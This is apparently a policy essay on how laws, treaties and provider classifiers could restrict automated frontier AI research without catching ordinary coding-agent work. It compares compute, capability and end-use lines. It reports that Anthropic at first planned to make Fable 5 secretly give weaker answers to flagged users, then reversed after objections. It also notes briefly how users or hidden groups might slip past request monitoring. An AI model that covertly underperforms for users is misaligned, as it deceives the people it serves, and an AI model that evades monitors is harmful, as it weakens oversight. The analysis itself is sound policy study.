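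A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts one kind of remote access. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

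If a data centre in Norway buys American chips and rents them to a Chinese AI company, BIS can regulate the rental without claiming that the Chinese company has imported anything. The chips are physical goods on the control list, and the rule places a condition on what their owner does with them. This is an ordinary end-use control, with a much stronger legal basis than the June letter.

The data centre has to find out who owns its customer and decide whether the amount of computing is significant. Unlike the classifiers on Fable 5, it does not have to assess what the customer is using the machines for, so the rule applies equally to a Chinese retailer and a Chinese AI laboratory that rent the same large number of chips.

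## How do current proposals define the research they would restrict?

None of the main proposals for controlling automated AI research is in force, and they differ in what they would control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed and would ban some research. In the US House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would mainly give the government information, while the planned SAFE AI Act would also let it stop dangerous models. The Institute for Progress and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have each published plans for managing the pace of the research.

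| Proposal | What it would regulate | Restriction or report? | Where an ordinary coding agent stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Research activities and the computing used in training | Restriction | Customers keep existing agents, but developers can do little to improve them |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 | A model's demonstrated abilities | Report | Depends on the meaning of "unprompted" |
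| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, August 2026 | A company's use of AI to develop AI | Report, under a voluntary agreement | Counts only when a company uses it to build frontier AI |
| SAFE AI Act, outlined November 2026 | Frontier AI companies and their models | Both | Probably inside if it runs on a frontier model |
| Institute for Progress plan, 2026 | Computing power and staff | Incentives, once risk passes a threshold | Outside, and likely to gain resources |
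| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | The speed of development | Restriction | Affected when a lab uses it to build the next model |

### The trouble with defining a ban by its outcome

The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition would be a poor legal test on its own. Nobody could safely find out whether a system met it, a court could not wait for proof, and a developer could sincerely deny building such a system.

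The drafters therefore attached the ban to earlier steps that an inspector can observe. If a developer exceeded the treaty's limits without authorisation, the coalition of member states would assume that the developer was trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to show that the developer had exceeded the limit. The drafters would have preferred to limit training by what the finished system could do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They contrast their approach with the treaty on blinding laser weapons, which forbids states from transferring them but does not try to stop anyone from testing one or making one by accident.

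One advantage of wording based on outcomes is that developers cannot escape it by changing technique. The drafters worry that a treaty against machine learning alone would encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by some other method. The 2020 American rule on satellite-image software had a similar weakness. The proposed treaty combines the two approaches, with numerical limits on training and a broader description of forbidden research.

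### Limits on training, and why they are not enough

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 American rule on model weights. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that its code used only techniques on an approved list. Developers would need no permission for runs below 10^22. They could train existing models further, but with no more than 10^23 operations.

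The drafters chose the lower limit partly to spare hobbyists. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper limit. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility.

These limits would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without permission. The drafters restrict research as well as training mainly for this reason.

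Much of the research also needs only small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites Barnett's 2025 analysis of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of these methods with roughly 10^21 operations or fewer, a tenth of the amount at which the treaty's monitoring begins. The benefits of other ideas appear only at larger scale, so the training limits would still hinder some researchers.

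### Which research the treaty would forbid

Article VIII of the treaty restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the computing it needs
- ways to train AI across scattered computers, outside monitored facilities
- advances in making AI chips
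- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Under the proposed treaty, a technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they would have to prevent. The treaty permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

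Under the treaty, a hospital could probably continue fine-tuning a model on its discharge letters. Running eight H100s for ten hours would use only about 3% of the computing at which monitoring begins, and the model has a specific medical purpose. A frontier lab's first test of a new training algorithm might use no more computing than that, but it could fall under Article VIII because the lab wants a method that would improve general-purpose models. The treaty therefore distinguishes the two cases by how widely the result would apply.

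The faster GPU kernel is harder to classify. One kernel is unlikely to cut the cost of training "dramatically", so the article's wording seems to exclude it. But according to the drafters' notes, the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, which would include the kernel. A software company would have to know which version applied before asking a coding agent to write one.

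Companies could ask the technical body for a ruling, as exporters of cryptography once asked the State Department. The body could also change the boundary. In urgent cases, its director could change it immediately for up to 30 days, but the change would last longer only if the United States and China both agreed. This would allow the rule to be updated as the technology changes, though research that was legal when it began might become illegal.

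For enforcement in the United States, the drafters suggest using existing law, including the deemed-export rules and the munitions regulations that once covered cryptography. The deemed-export rules alone would be a poor fit because they would not stop a company whose researchers were all American.

### What the treaty would do to coding agents

Businesses could keep using their existing coding agents, because the treaty aims to preserve current AI services. Improving those agents would be much harder. The treaty does not list software engineering among its examples of permitted applications, and a developer would struggle to argue that it belongs there, since an agent better at programming in general is also better at programming AI experiments. The developer could still make small improvements with approved methods, within the limits on further training.

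The treaty also has an unusual definition of "methods used to create frontier models". It includes training algorithms and ways of generating data, but excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, "such as prompting". The page of instructions in Karpathy's autoresearch would therefore not count as a frontier method. The experiments could still be restricted research, because Article VIII does not use this definition. The treaty could then restrict what the agent did without having to control the instructions, which would weaken any free-speech objection.

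A bigger difficulty is that the drafters were writing about the AI of 2025. It was not obvious to them that ordinary use of existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so they focused on preventing new training. They also wrote that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control the use of finished models too, which would be more invasive. OpenAI has since reported reaching its goal of an automated research intern. By the drafters' reasoning, a treaty signed now might have to govern what people ask their coding agents to do.

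### Twenty-eight ways to check compliance

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) uses the draft treaty as its framework and describes 28 mechanisms, but does not specify exactly what research to forbid.

| Target | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; searches for unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from national leaders; lie detection; sting operations |
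| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring of staff computers; monitoring of chip-design software; monitoring of chip factories; signed statements by staff; review of research plans; review of results before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in AI ability; secure workplaces |
| Known AI chips | 5 | Review of training methods; review of training data; monitoring of what people ask models to do; monitoring for experiments; running only approved models |
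| Spread of dangerous abilities | 3 | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research; preventing such models from spreading; protecting existing algorithms and data |

Some of these measures have long precedents. American nuclear power plants, for example, have had resident government inspectors since 1978. Others, such as paying whistleblowers or interviewing researchers, barely involve coding agents. The paper rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best ways to find secret projects, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. For declared organisations, it favours automated checks, which would involve coding agents directly.

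One such check would use an AI system to read a company's code and report only what inspectors need to know, such as whether a program contains a new training algorithm. This would protect trade secrets better than human review would. But the system would have to recognise new algorithms reliably, resist attempts to trick it, and examine all the relevant code.

Another proposal would screen everything people ask AI models to do, and the models' answers. AI companies already screen requests for other forbidden uses, so adding AI research to the list should be fairly easy, according to the paper. It says that proving to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything would be much harder, and that users could disguise their work. The web shop's request to fix a rounding error would go through the same filter as the frontier lab's experiment, and Fable 5's classifiers have already shown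 that such a filter can block harmless debugging.

Two of the mechanisms would restrict coding agents regardless of how customers used them. Inspectors could let AI chips run only models known to be incapable of restricted research, which would exclude many good coding agents. Alternatively, governments could prevent anyone from developing models capable of that research. The paper suggests that an agreement might do this by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. Either mechanism would be simpler to apply than judging each project, but would give up on exempting commercial coding agents.

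The paper names the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 entry on intrusion software as the closest precedent for controls on the spread of models that can do AI research. The precedent is discouraging because the entry took years to fix.

The paper also informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut the effort in frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law. The author calls the figure speculative. The estimate also depends on people knowing what the law forbids. Researchers working near an unclear boundary might stop harmless work too, as some sites did when they removed all the cryptography from Kerberos.

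### American bills that ask for reports

The AI Incident Reporting Act would base its reporting requirement on what a model can do. The Commerce Department would first decide which models and developers could pose significant risks. Those developers would then have seven days to report evidence that a covered model, "when unprompted", can "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. They would have to report it only if they know, or reasonably believe, that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

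The clause's scope depends on the word "unprompted", which the bill does not define. Coding agents normally act on tasks that people give them. If any instruction counts as a prompt, a company could have agents do most of its research without having to report it. If the word means only that nobody was deliberately trying to draw out that ability, many of today's leading coding agents might qualify, since the clause covers "engineering" as well as research. Elsewhere in the same list, the bill explicitly excludes some behaviour that appears only in tests designed to provoke it, but it does not use that clearer wording for AI research.

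A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of the violation. Governments could use the reports to respond to a threat to national security or public safety, but with a few exceptions, they could not use them to regulate the company or take action against it. This restriction would make companies more likely to be candid, and it means the bill would not create a licensing system for AI research. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one sponsor, a Republican, and no amendments.

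The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act covers how companies use AI as well as what their models can do. It would apply when a frontier developer agrees to let the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test a model before release. The agreement would have to let NIST ask how far the company had used AI "to facilitate or conduct" research on the new model or its development. The company might have to supply figures it already keeps, or estimate how much of this work AI had done "without human review" and explain its method. NIST would also have to test whether the new model could do AI research autonomously.

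Using a coding agent to build a frontier model would count, because the agent would at least be facilitating development, but a web shop's use of the same agent would not. This distinction is much easier to draw than the treaty's, because the company already knows which teams are building its next model and little is at stake if it misclassifies some work.

But the figure for unreviewed work could mislead. If agents wrote 80% of a company's code and an engineer glanced at every change before approving it, the company might report that AI had done nothing without human review. A company whose agents did less would appear more automated if its engineers skipped some checks. The bill's request for the company's method would help officials notice such differences, but the bill sets no standard for how careful a review has to be.

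The bill also imposes nothing on a company that refuses federal testing. Its sponsors present this as an advantage because it avoids new mandates on American companies, according to Capitol Releases. But a company could be less likely to volunteer if its use of AI were embarrassing or commercially sensitive.

A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would regulate developers' internal use of their own models, where most automated research happens. The July 2026 version that IFP describes would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from this use and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Internal use is easier to identify than research, but it also includes unrelated work such as a lab's accounting. A revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

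### Powers to stop a model

The SAFE AI Act would do more than require reporting. Three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the bill for comment in November 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the law would require safety plans and incident reports from frontier AI companies, with civil penalties for violations. It would also let the government use emergency powers against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

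The announcement does not mention automated AI research. The emergency power would depend on how dangerous a model is, so officials would not have to decide whether someone was using it for research or ordinary programming. They could presumably stop a coding agent too, if it were dangerous enough. Much would then depend on the evidence and procedure that the final text requires, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows.

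Transformer reports that the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Such a limit could slow automated research without defining it, because it would apply to growth in capabilities however a company achieved it. But officials would need an agreed measure of capability, and would have to decide what a company should do when a model turned out more capable than expected.

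### Slowing research by moving resources

The July 2026 letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It proposed no rule and did not define automated development. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that Dean Ball, who signed the letter, said he and most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Another person quoted there liked the idea of a speed limit but did not know how to measure the speed.

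The Institute for Progress tried to make the request more specific. Under its plan, experts would first identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, developing new applications, making its models safer or helping society withstand the effects of new AI abilities.

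Suppose a lab uses 60,000 chips for its own research and 40,000 to run its models for customers. If it crossed a threshold, it might move 20,000 chips from research to serving customers. Businesses could then use their coding agents more, while the lab ran fewer experiments. The lab would lose less money than under a ban, which might make the plan easier to accept.

Because the plan regulates resources, a company could usually tell whether a chip was serving paying customers or its own researchers. But some customers are AI developers, and if the company used its extra capacity to sell coding agents to a rival, part of the research might move to that rival. The institute also leaves the hardest question of definition for later: whether the plan should cover research above a certain speed or research on particular abilities. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to prepare voluntary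 guidelines, but does not argue that the present level of automation justifies using them.

### A wait between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would combine risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

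The word "full" narrows the definition considerably. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes recursive self-improvement as a situation "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI", and reports early signs of it already. By that definition, a lab that uses an ordinary coding agent to fix its training code may be part of the process. If Khanna's planned ban on recursively self-improving models used such a broad definition, it could cover many of the tools that programmers use now. Amodei's version targets a later stage, in which AI does much more of the work.

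The waiting period would temporarily restrict using a model to build the next frontier model. A web shop does not build frontier models, so it would have no reason to wait. The waiting period resembles Howard's proposal to restrict the leading lab, except that it would expire and would also cover other developers.

If each much stronger generation of models had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, a lab could complete at most about four such generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and training time would lower both numbers. Progress would still be rapid, but a much stronger model could not appear every week.

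A company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them "much stronger" than the one before, unless the law counted their combined effect. Legislators would also have to decide what counts as helping to build the next model. If they included all programming, the lab's engineers would have to use an older coding agent during the wait, even to fix a data loader. If they included only choosing and designing experiments, the new model could still write the code for every experiment a person designed.

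## Which kinds of line could separate coding agents from AI research?

Export officials have drawn lines by what an item can do, what its makers designed it for, how people use it, who uses it and what physical inputs it needs. Legislators could draw any of these kinds of line around AI research. We can compare them by how they would treat five jobs that one commercial coding agent might do: repairing a web shop's failing test, fixing a retailer's data loader, speeding up a GPU kernel, running a hospital's fine-tuning sweep and testing a frontier lab's new training algorithm. A good line would restrict the lab's job and allow the web shop's, the retailer's and the hospital's. Whether it should restrict the kernel job is arguable, since a lab may benefit from the faster kernel.

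| Line | Failing test | Data loader | GPU kernel | Fine-tuning sweep | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold, if the model is above it | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Agent "specially designed" for AI research | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Declared end use | Free | Free | Free | Free | Restricted if the lab is honest |
| Observed end use | Rarely flagged | Sometimes flagged | Sometimes flagged | Sometimes flagged | Usually flagged |
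| Licences for frontier developers | Free | Free | Free | Free | Restricted |
| Large amounts of compute | Free | Free | Free | Free | Restricted only at large scale |

Licences for frontier developers look best here, partly because the example has already identified the lab. A regulator would have to do that first.

### What the model can do

A capability threshold would require a licence to use any model that performs above a set level at AI research. It would treat all of a model's users the same, whatever they used it for. A web shop would need a licence to fix a rounding error with a model above the threshold, while a lab could run as many AI experiments as it liked with a model just below it.

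Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind, which a model reaches if it could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached it, because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones, and the company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the next version again rated the risk from automated AI research as low.

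Yet when Anthropic released Fable 5, which uses the same weights as Mythos 5, it limited customers' use of the model for frontier AI development. In the original wording, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic explained that recent models could "accelerate their own development". A model can therefore speed up research enough to worry its developer even if it is far from able to replace researchers. A legislator who lowered the threshold to cover such models would probably also cover most of the best coding agents.

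Testing is also difficult because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes, nobody can currently put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do. A poor score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's ability. The paper therefore leans towards a list of approved models over a list of banned ones. Under an approved list, every new coding agent would have to wait for clearance.

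A capability threshold is more useful for placing duties on developers than for restricting customers. Officials would test each model once instead of examining millions of users. If a model crossed the threshold, its developer might have to report how it used the model internally, but a customer such as a web shop would be unaffected.

### What the makers designed it for

In 2026, SIPRI researcher Kolja Brockmann examined how existing export rules apply to AI algorithms, training data and models, each of which can count as software or technology. The rules cover unlisted software if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. They cover technology only if the listed item requires it to reach the controlled level of performance.

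Brockmann concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms would mostly fail the "required" test, even if the finished model were a controlled item, because they have so many other uses. Training data is easier to classify once people have selected, labelled and structured it, since each step reveals more about its intended use. Labelled photographs of tanks suggest a military use much more clearly than a collection of web pages does. Many arms companies commission their own data, which makes it easier for officials to classify. But some general models sold off the shelf can also end up in weapons or surveillance systems, and Brockmann accepts that export controls cannot cover all of them without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

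A commercial coding agent is a general product of this kind. Its makers designed it for programming, so a rule about agents specially designed for AI research would cover none of the five jobs, not even the lab's. The rule would cover specialised products, such as Hugging Face's ml-intern, an agent that researches and writes machine-learning code. But it might restrict the wrong user, because a hospital could use such an agent for its fine-tuning sweep while a frontier lab used a general one. SIPRI also notes that export rules generally exempt software in the public domain, and Hugging Face has put ml-intern's code online.

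Drafters could instead apply the test to the lab's private training code, which its engineers wrote to build frontier models. That would be closer to the target, but the code also contains data loaders, software tests and other routine parts. To separate those from the important methods, officials might borrow the "required" test, under which only techniques "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a threshold need a licence.

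That test works best when each technique contributes independently. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computing power various improvements to language models saved. If the improvements had been independent, multiplying their separate effects would have given a 21.7-fold saving, but together they gave a 7.9-fold saving. A technique's contribution therefore depends on which others the developer already uses. Officials could find that a different method took the model over the threshold at each lab.

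### What the customer declares

Under a declaration rule, customers would state whether they were using an agent for frontier AI research, and the provider would accept the answer unless it had reason to doubt it. The rule would cost little and hardly affect ordinary programmers. The web shop, the retailer and the hospital could all truthfully answer no, as long as the form explained that fine-tuning an existing model did not count.

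The kernel's author could also truthfully answer no, even if every frontier lab later used the kernel to train models faster. A rule based on purpose would not cover this contribution, because the author's purpose was innocent.

Large AI companies would probably answer honestly. They have lawyers, reputations and thousands of employees who might expose a lie, and prosecutors might find it easier to prove a false statement than to prove that a disputed experiment was "frontier research". The rule would be weakest against developers with less to lose. Anthropic's contracts already had a term of this kind, which forbids customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The company added technical enforcement in June because a contract does little to restrain "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

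### What the provider observes

Anthropic enforces an observed end-use line on a general coding agent by using classifiers to check requests to Fable 5 for signs of frontier model development. Its examples are building the systems that run a model's main training or the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic said that the vast majority of AI research should be unaffected.

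At first, Anthropic did not plan to tell users when this happened. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, because the company would alter the user's instructions or adjust the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original text, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

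AI researchers objected strongly. A programmer who got bad advice could not tell whether the problem was hard, the model was confused or Anthropic had weakened the answer on purpose. Anthropic backed down the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It now either sends flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user, or blocks them and tells software developers why.

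In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. According to Fortune (2026), the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new version. By September, Anthropic listed this classifier among those with its lowest false positive rates, though it gave no figure.

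The harmless jobs likely to be hardest to separate from AI research are writing a data loader, writing a kernel and running a fine-tuning sweep. Every training system has a data loader, and a frontier lab would need fast kernels too. The blogger Jonathon Ready points out that ordinary software companies now do work that only AI labs used to do, such as training models that convert text into numbers for searching, building models that reorder search results, and fine-tuning small language models.

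A classifier can use the context of a request to tell these cases apart. Anthropic says the checks on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which have the same category of safeguard, cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A lab could not easily disguise its work as a series of small repairs if the agent had to open the lab's training code for each one. But the retailer's agent might cause a false alarm by opening a web page about training large models, even if nobody had asked about the subject. Anthropic also considers signs of how trustworthy an account is, so it already combines observed use with some information about the user.

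### Why a 99% accurate classifier can be wrong 99% of the time

Frontier AI research is probably a tiny share of what people do with coding agents, so it is hard to detect without wrongly flagging many users, even with a very accurate classifier.

Suppose that people run 100 million coding sessions, of which 10,000 are frontier AI research, and that a classifier correctly labels 99% of the research sessions and 99% of the ordinary ones. It would flag 9,900 research sessions but also 999,900 ordinary ones, so only about 1% of the flagged sessions would be research.

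At five minutes per flag, inspectors would need about 84,000 hours to check them all, or a year's work for more than 40 people. For even half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 ordinary sessions.

Now suppose the provider runs the same classifier only on sessions tied to large amounts of compute, such as those in which an agent can start jobs on a big cluster. There are 1 million such sessions, and 8,000 of them are research.

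| | All sessions | Only sessions tied to large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions checked | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Research sessions among them | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Research sessions caught | 9,900 | 7,920 |
| Ordinary sessions wrongly flagged | 999,900 | 9,920 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1% | About 44% |
| Research sessions missed, out of 10,000 | 100 | 2,080 |

The same classifier now produces far more useful flags because research is more common among the sessions it checks. An inspector could review all the flagged sessions in about 1,500 hours. But the rule misses 2,080 research sessions instead of 100, including 2,000 that the classifier never checked because they used little compute.

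These numbers are invented, and real classifiers may do better. If Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% was right, its hidden safeguard cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 0.03% of ordinary traffic, about a thirtieth of the example's error rate. The estimate does not measure how much frontier research the safeguard missed, and it was made before the change to visible warnings.

Anthropic and the US government's nuclear security agency built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, an easier subject to classify than AI research. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). These results are encouraging, but measuring an error rate as low as one in 10,000 would require tens of thousands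 of harmless conversations. Weapons design also has a more distinctive vocabulary than AI research, which shares most of its terms and tools with ordinary machine learning.

The number of errors a government can tolerate depends on what happens to flagged requests. A programmer whose request goes to a slightly weaker model loses some quality and perhaps some time. If flagged work instead had to wait for an official's approval, the 999,900 mistakes in the example would make the rule unworkable. Observed end use is therefore better for choosing cases to review than for deciding who has broken the law.

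### Who the customer is

A government could require licences from everyone who uses a powerful coding agent, or only from a short list of organisations. The bank certificates of 1997 loosened controls for approved institutions, giving them more than the public got. Anthropic does something similar with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its newer pair of public and restricted versions. It has a verification programme for life sciences and planned another for cybersecurity. Applicants in those fields can often point to a laboratory or network they are responsible for.

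Approving every user of coding agents would be unworkable because there are so many and nearly all are harmless. Requiring licences only from a short list of frontier developers would be far more practical. Web shops, retailers, kernel authors and hospitals would never have to apply.

A list of companies that need a licence to use coding agents would also restrict their ordinary software work. Engineers at a frontier lab use the same agents to fix failing tests and maintain the billing system and website. If the licence covered all use of coding agents, the lab would need permission for this work too. If it covered only research, officials would still have to define research, though for a few companies instead of millions of customers.

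A control based on a list would miss anyone the government had not thought to include. A start-up might have a good idea before it had much computing power, or a listed lab might pay an unlisted contractor to run experiments. Rules about ownership, like those BIS uses for rented chips, would catch some of these arrangements, but not an academic who discovered a better training method and published it.

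Jeremy Howard's proposal to bar only the leading lab from using its own best model for frontier work shows another problem with lists. Fortune (2026) reported his argument that the frontier would then "by definition" not advance, but this doesn't follow, because the lab in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one. The restriction would then pass to the new leader, and the old leader could use the new model to overtake it. The proposal would spread power among companies, which seems to be a large part of its appeal, but it might not slow progress at the frontier.

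Officials could also license people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, although estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. A register of tens of thousands of people is manageable, but it would become less useful as AI systems took over more of the work, because developers would need fewer of the people on it.

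### How much computing the work needs

Officials could apply a compute threshold, like the old limits on encryption key length, without having to interpret anyone's purpose. Whether it would restrict the right work depends on how much computing AI research needs, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing went into the experiments that introduced 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed less processing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, was developed on a single machine with eight older chips that were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

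The collection also includes faster kernels such as FlashAttention, which performs one of a language model's main calculations more efficiently without changing the result. Its developers used hardware equal to about two and a half H100s. A compute limit loose enough to exempt the hospital would also have exempted FlashAttention, even though FlashAttention was used to train Llama 3.

What a limit covers also depends on whether it counts total operations or chips. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, because the researchers only had to show that a new method gave the same result faster. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. One method of spreading training across machines used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, so a cap on the number of chips would have covered it even though a cap on total operations would not.

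Barnett concludes that compute caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that companies kept secret, so the research used more compute than he counted. But the researchers had little reason to economise and might have managed with less under a cap.

Research also uses more computing each year. Among innovations that used a measurable amount, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A limit that would have missed half of past research might therefore cover more of future research.

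Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of these improvements on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain, or less than a hundredfold after adding gains that other researchers had reported. Much of the remaining gain seems to appear only in large models.

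The Transformer is the clearest case. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design for processing text, and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolated that the gap was about 77 times at the scale of large models in 2017 and kept growing.

They also examined Chinchilla scaling, a change in how developers divide computing between making a model bigger and giving it more data, named after the model that introduced it. By 2023, the two changes together accounted for 88% of the improvement they could reconstruct. They measured this share on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The two changes contributed factors of about 352 and 3.7 to a total of 3,360. Their test models were tiny, with no more than 29 million parameters, so the large-scale figures depend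 on the trend continuing.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because both cover the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Barnett estimates that the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations to develop, well within the reach of a small laboratory. Chinchilla scaling took about 10^23, some 2,600 times as many, because its developers had to train many models of different sizes to discover the rule. A strict compute limit would have prevented the work on Chinchilla scaling. People could still have invented the Transformer under that limit, but they would have missed most of its benefit.

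*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why this matters for automated research. Economists often assume that a model's capability, C, equals the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by the computing used in training, T:

C = A × T

Under this assumption, if AI researchers doubled A, C would also double, even if the lab never bought another chip. The paper argues that this is the wrong model, because algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large training runs. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only while the lab has enough computing power to use them. AI researchers could then greatly improve the algorithms, but the lab would benefit little until it had more chips.

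If the truth is near that extreme, a compute threshold could slow progress without covering every small experiment. Engineers in the industry also report that many ideas that do well in small experiments work poorly at larger scale, so the ideas need larger tests. But small experiments would still produce ideas worth testing, and a developer could collect them for years and apply them all at once if the limits ended or it found a way around them.

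A threshold set at thousands of chips would exempt four of the five jobs. It would cover the lab's later tests of its training algorithm but miss the first ones, which the 2,000 unchecked research sessions represent in the classifier example. Those wrongly covered would mainly be other large users of chips, such as a company training a big weather model or one running coding agents for millions of customers. Inspectors might distinguish training from ordinary use by monitoring power and memory traffic, but that alone would not show whether a training run was frontier research.

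### Three advantages over earlier software controls

AI regulators have some advantages that officials in the 1990s lacked. The most important may be that few organisations can train frontier models, whereas by 1999 foreign companies were selling hundreds of encryption products and any competent programmer could write another.

A small number of developers also makes classifiers more useful. Suppose an inspector runs the same 99% accurate classifier on 100,000 sessions inside one frontier lab, where 30,000 are research. It catches 29,700 of them and wrongly flags 700 ordinary sessions, so about 98% of its flags are correct, whereas nearly all of its flags on the public's sessions were wrong.

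The second advantage is that the provider of a hosted model can record each request and change the rules for every customer at once. Anthropic, for example, replaced its hidden safeguard within days. Officials could not see what people did with an exported encryption program, and nobody could recall PGP once it was online. Harvard Law Review explains that it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's request counts as an export. A domestic AI law would not need to call it one. This advantage disappears with models that people can download and run themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that a hidden group could use a capable model without any provider to watch it, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

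The third is that frontier training needs large data centres, which are much harder to hide than a diskette. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways governments could check activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, including security features inside chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually become confident that developers were following the rules at this scale, without intruding on smaller projects. Whistleblower programmes could start fairly soon, but the chip-based methods need much more development, and until then a determined developer could probably get around them.

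Baker and colleagues also point out that a rule can be easy to verify but still fail to achieve its purpose, as a compute limit would if better algorithms made it obsolete.

### Research with no border and no customer

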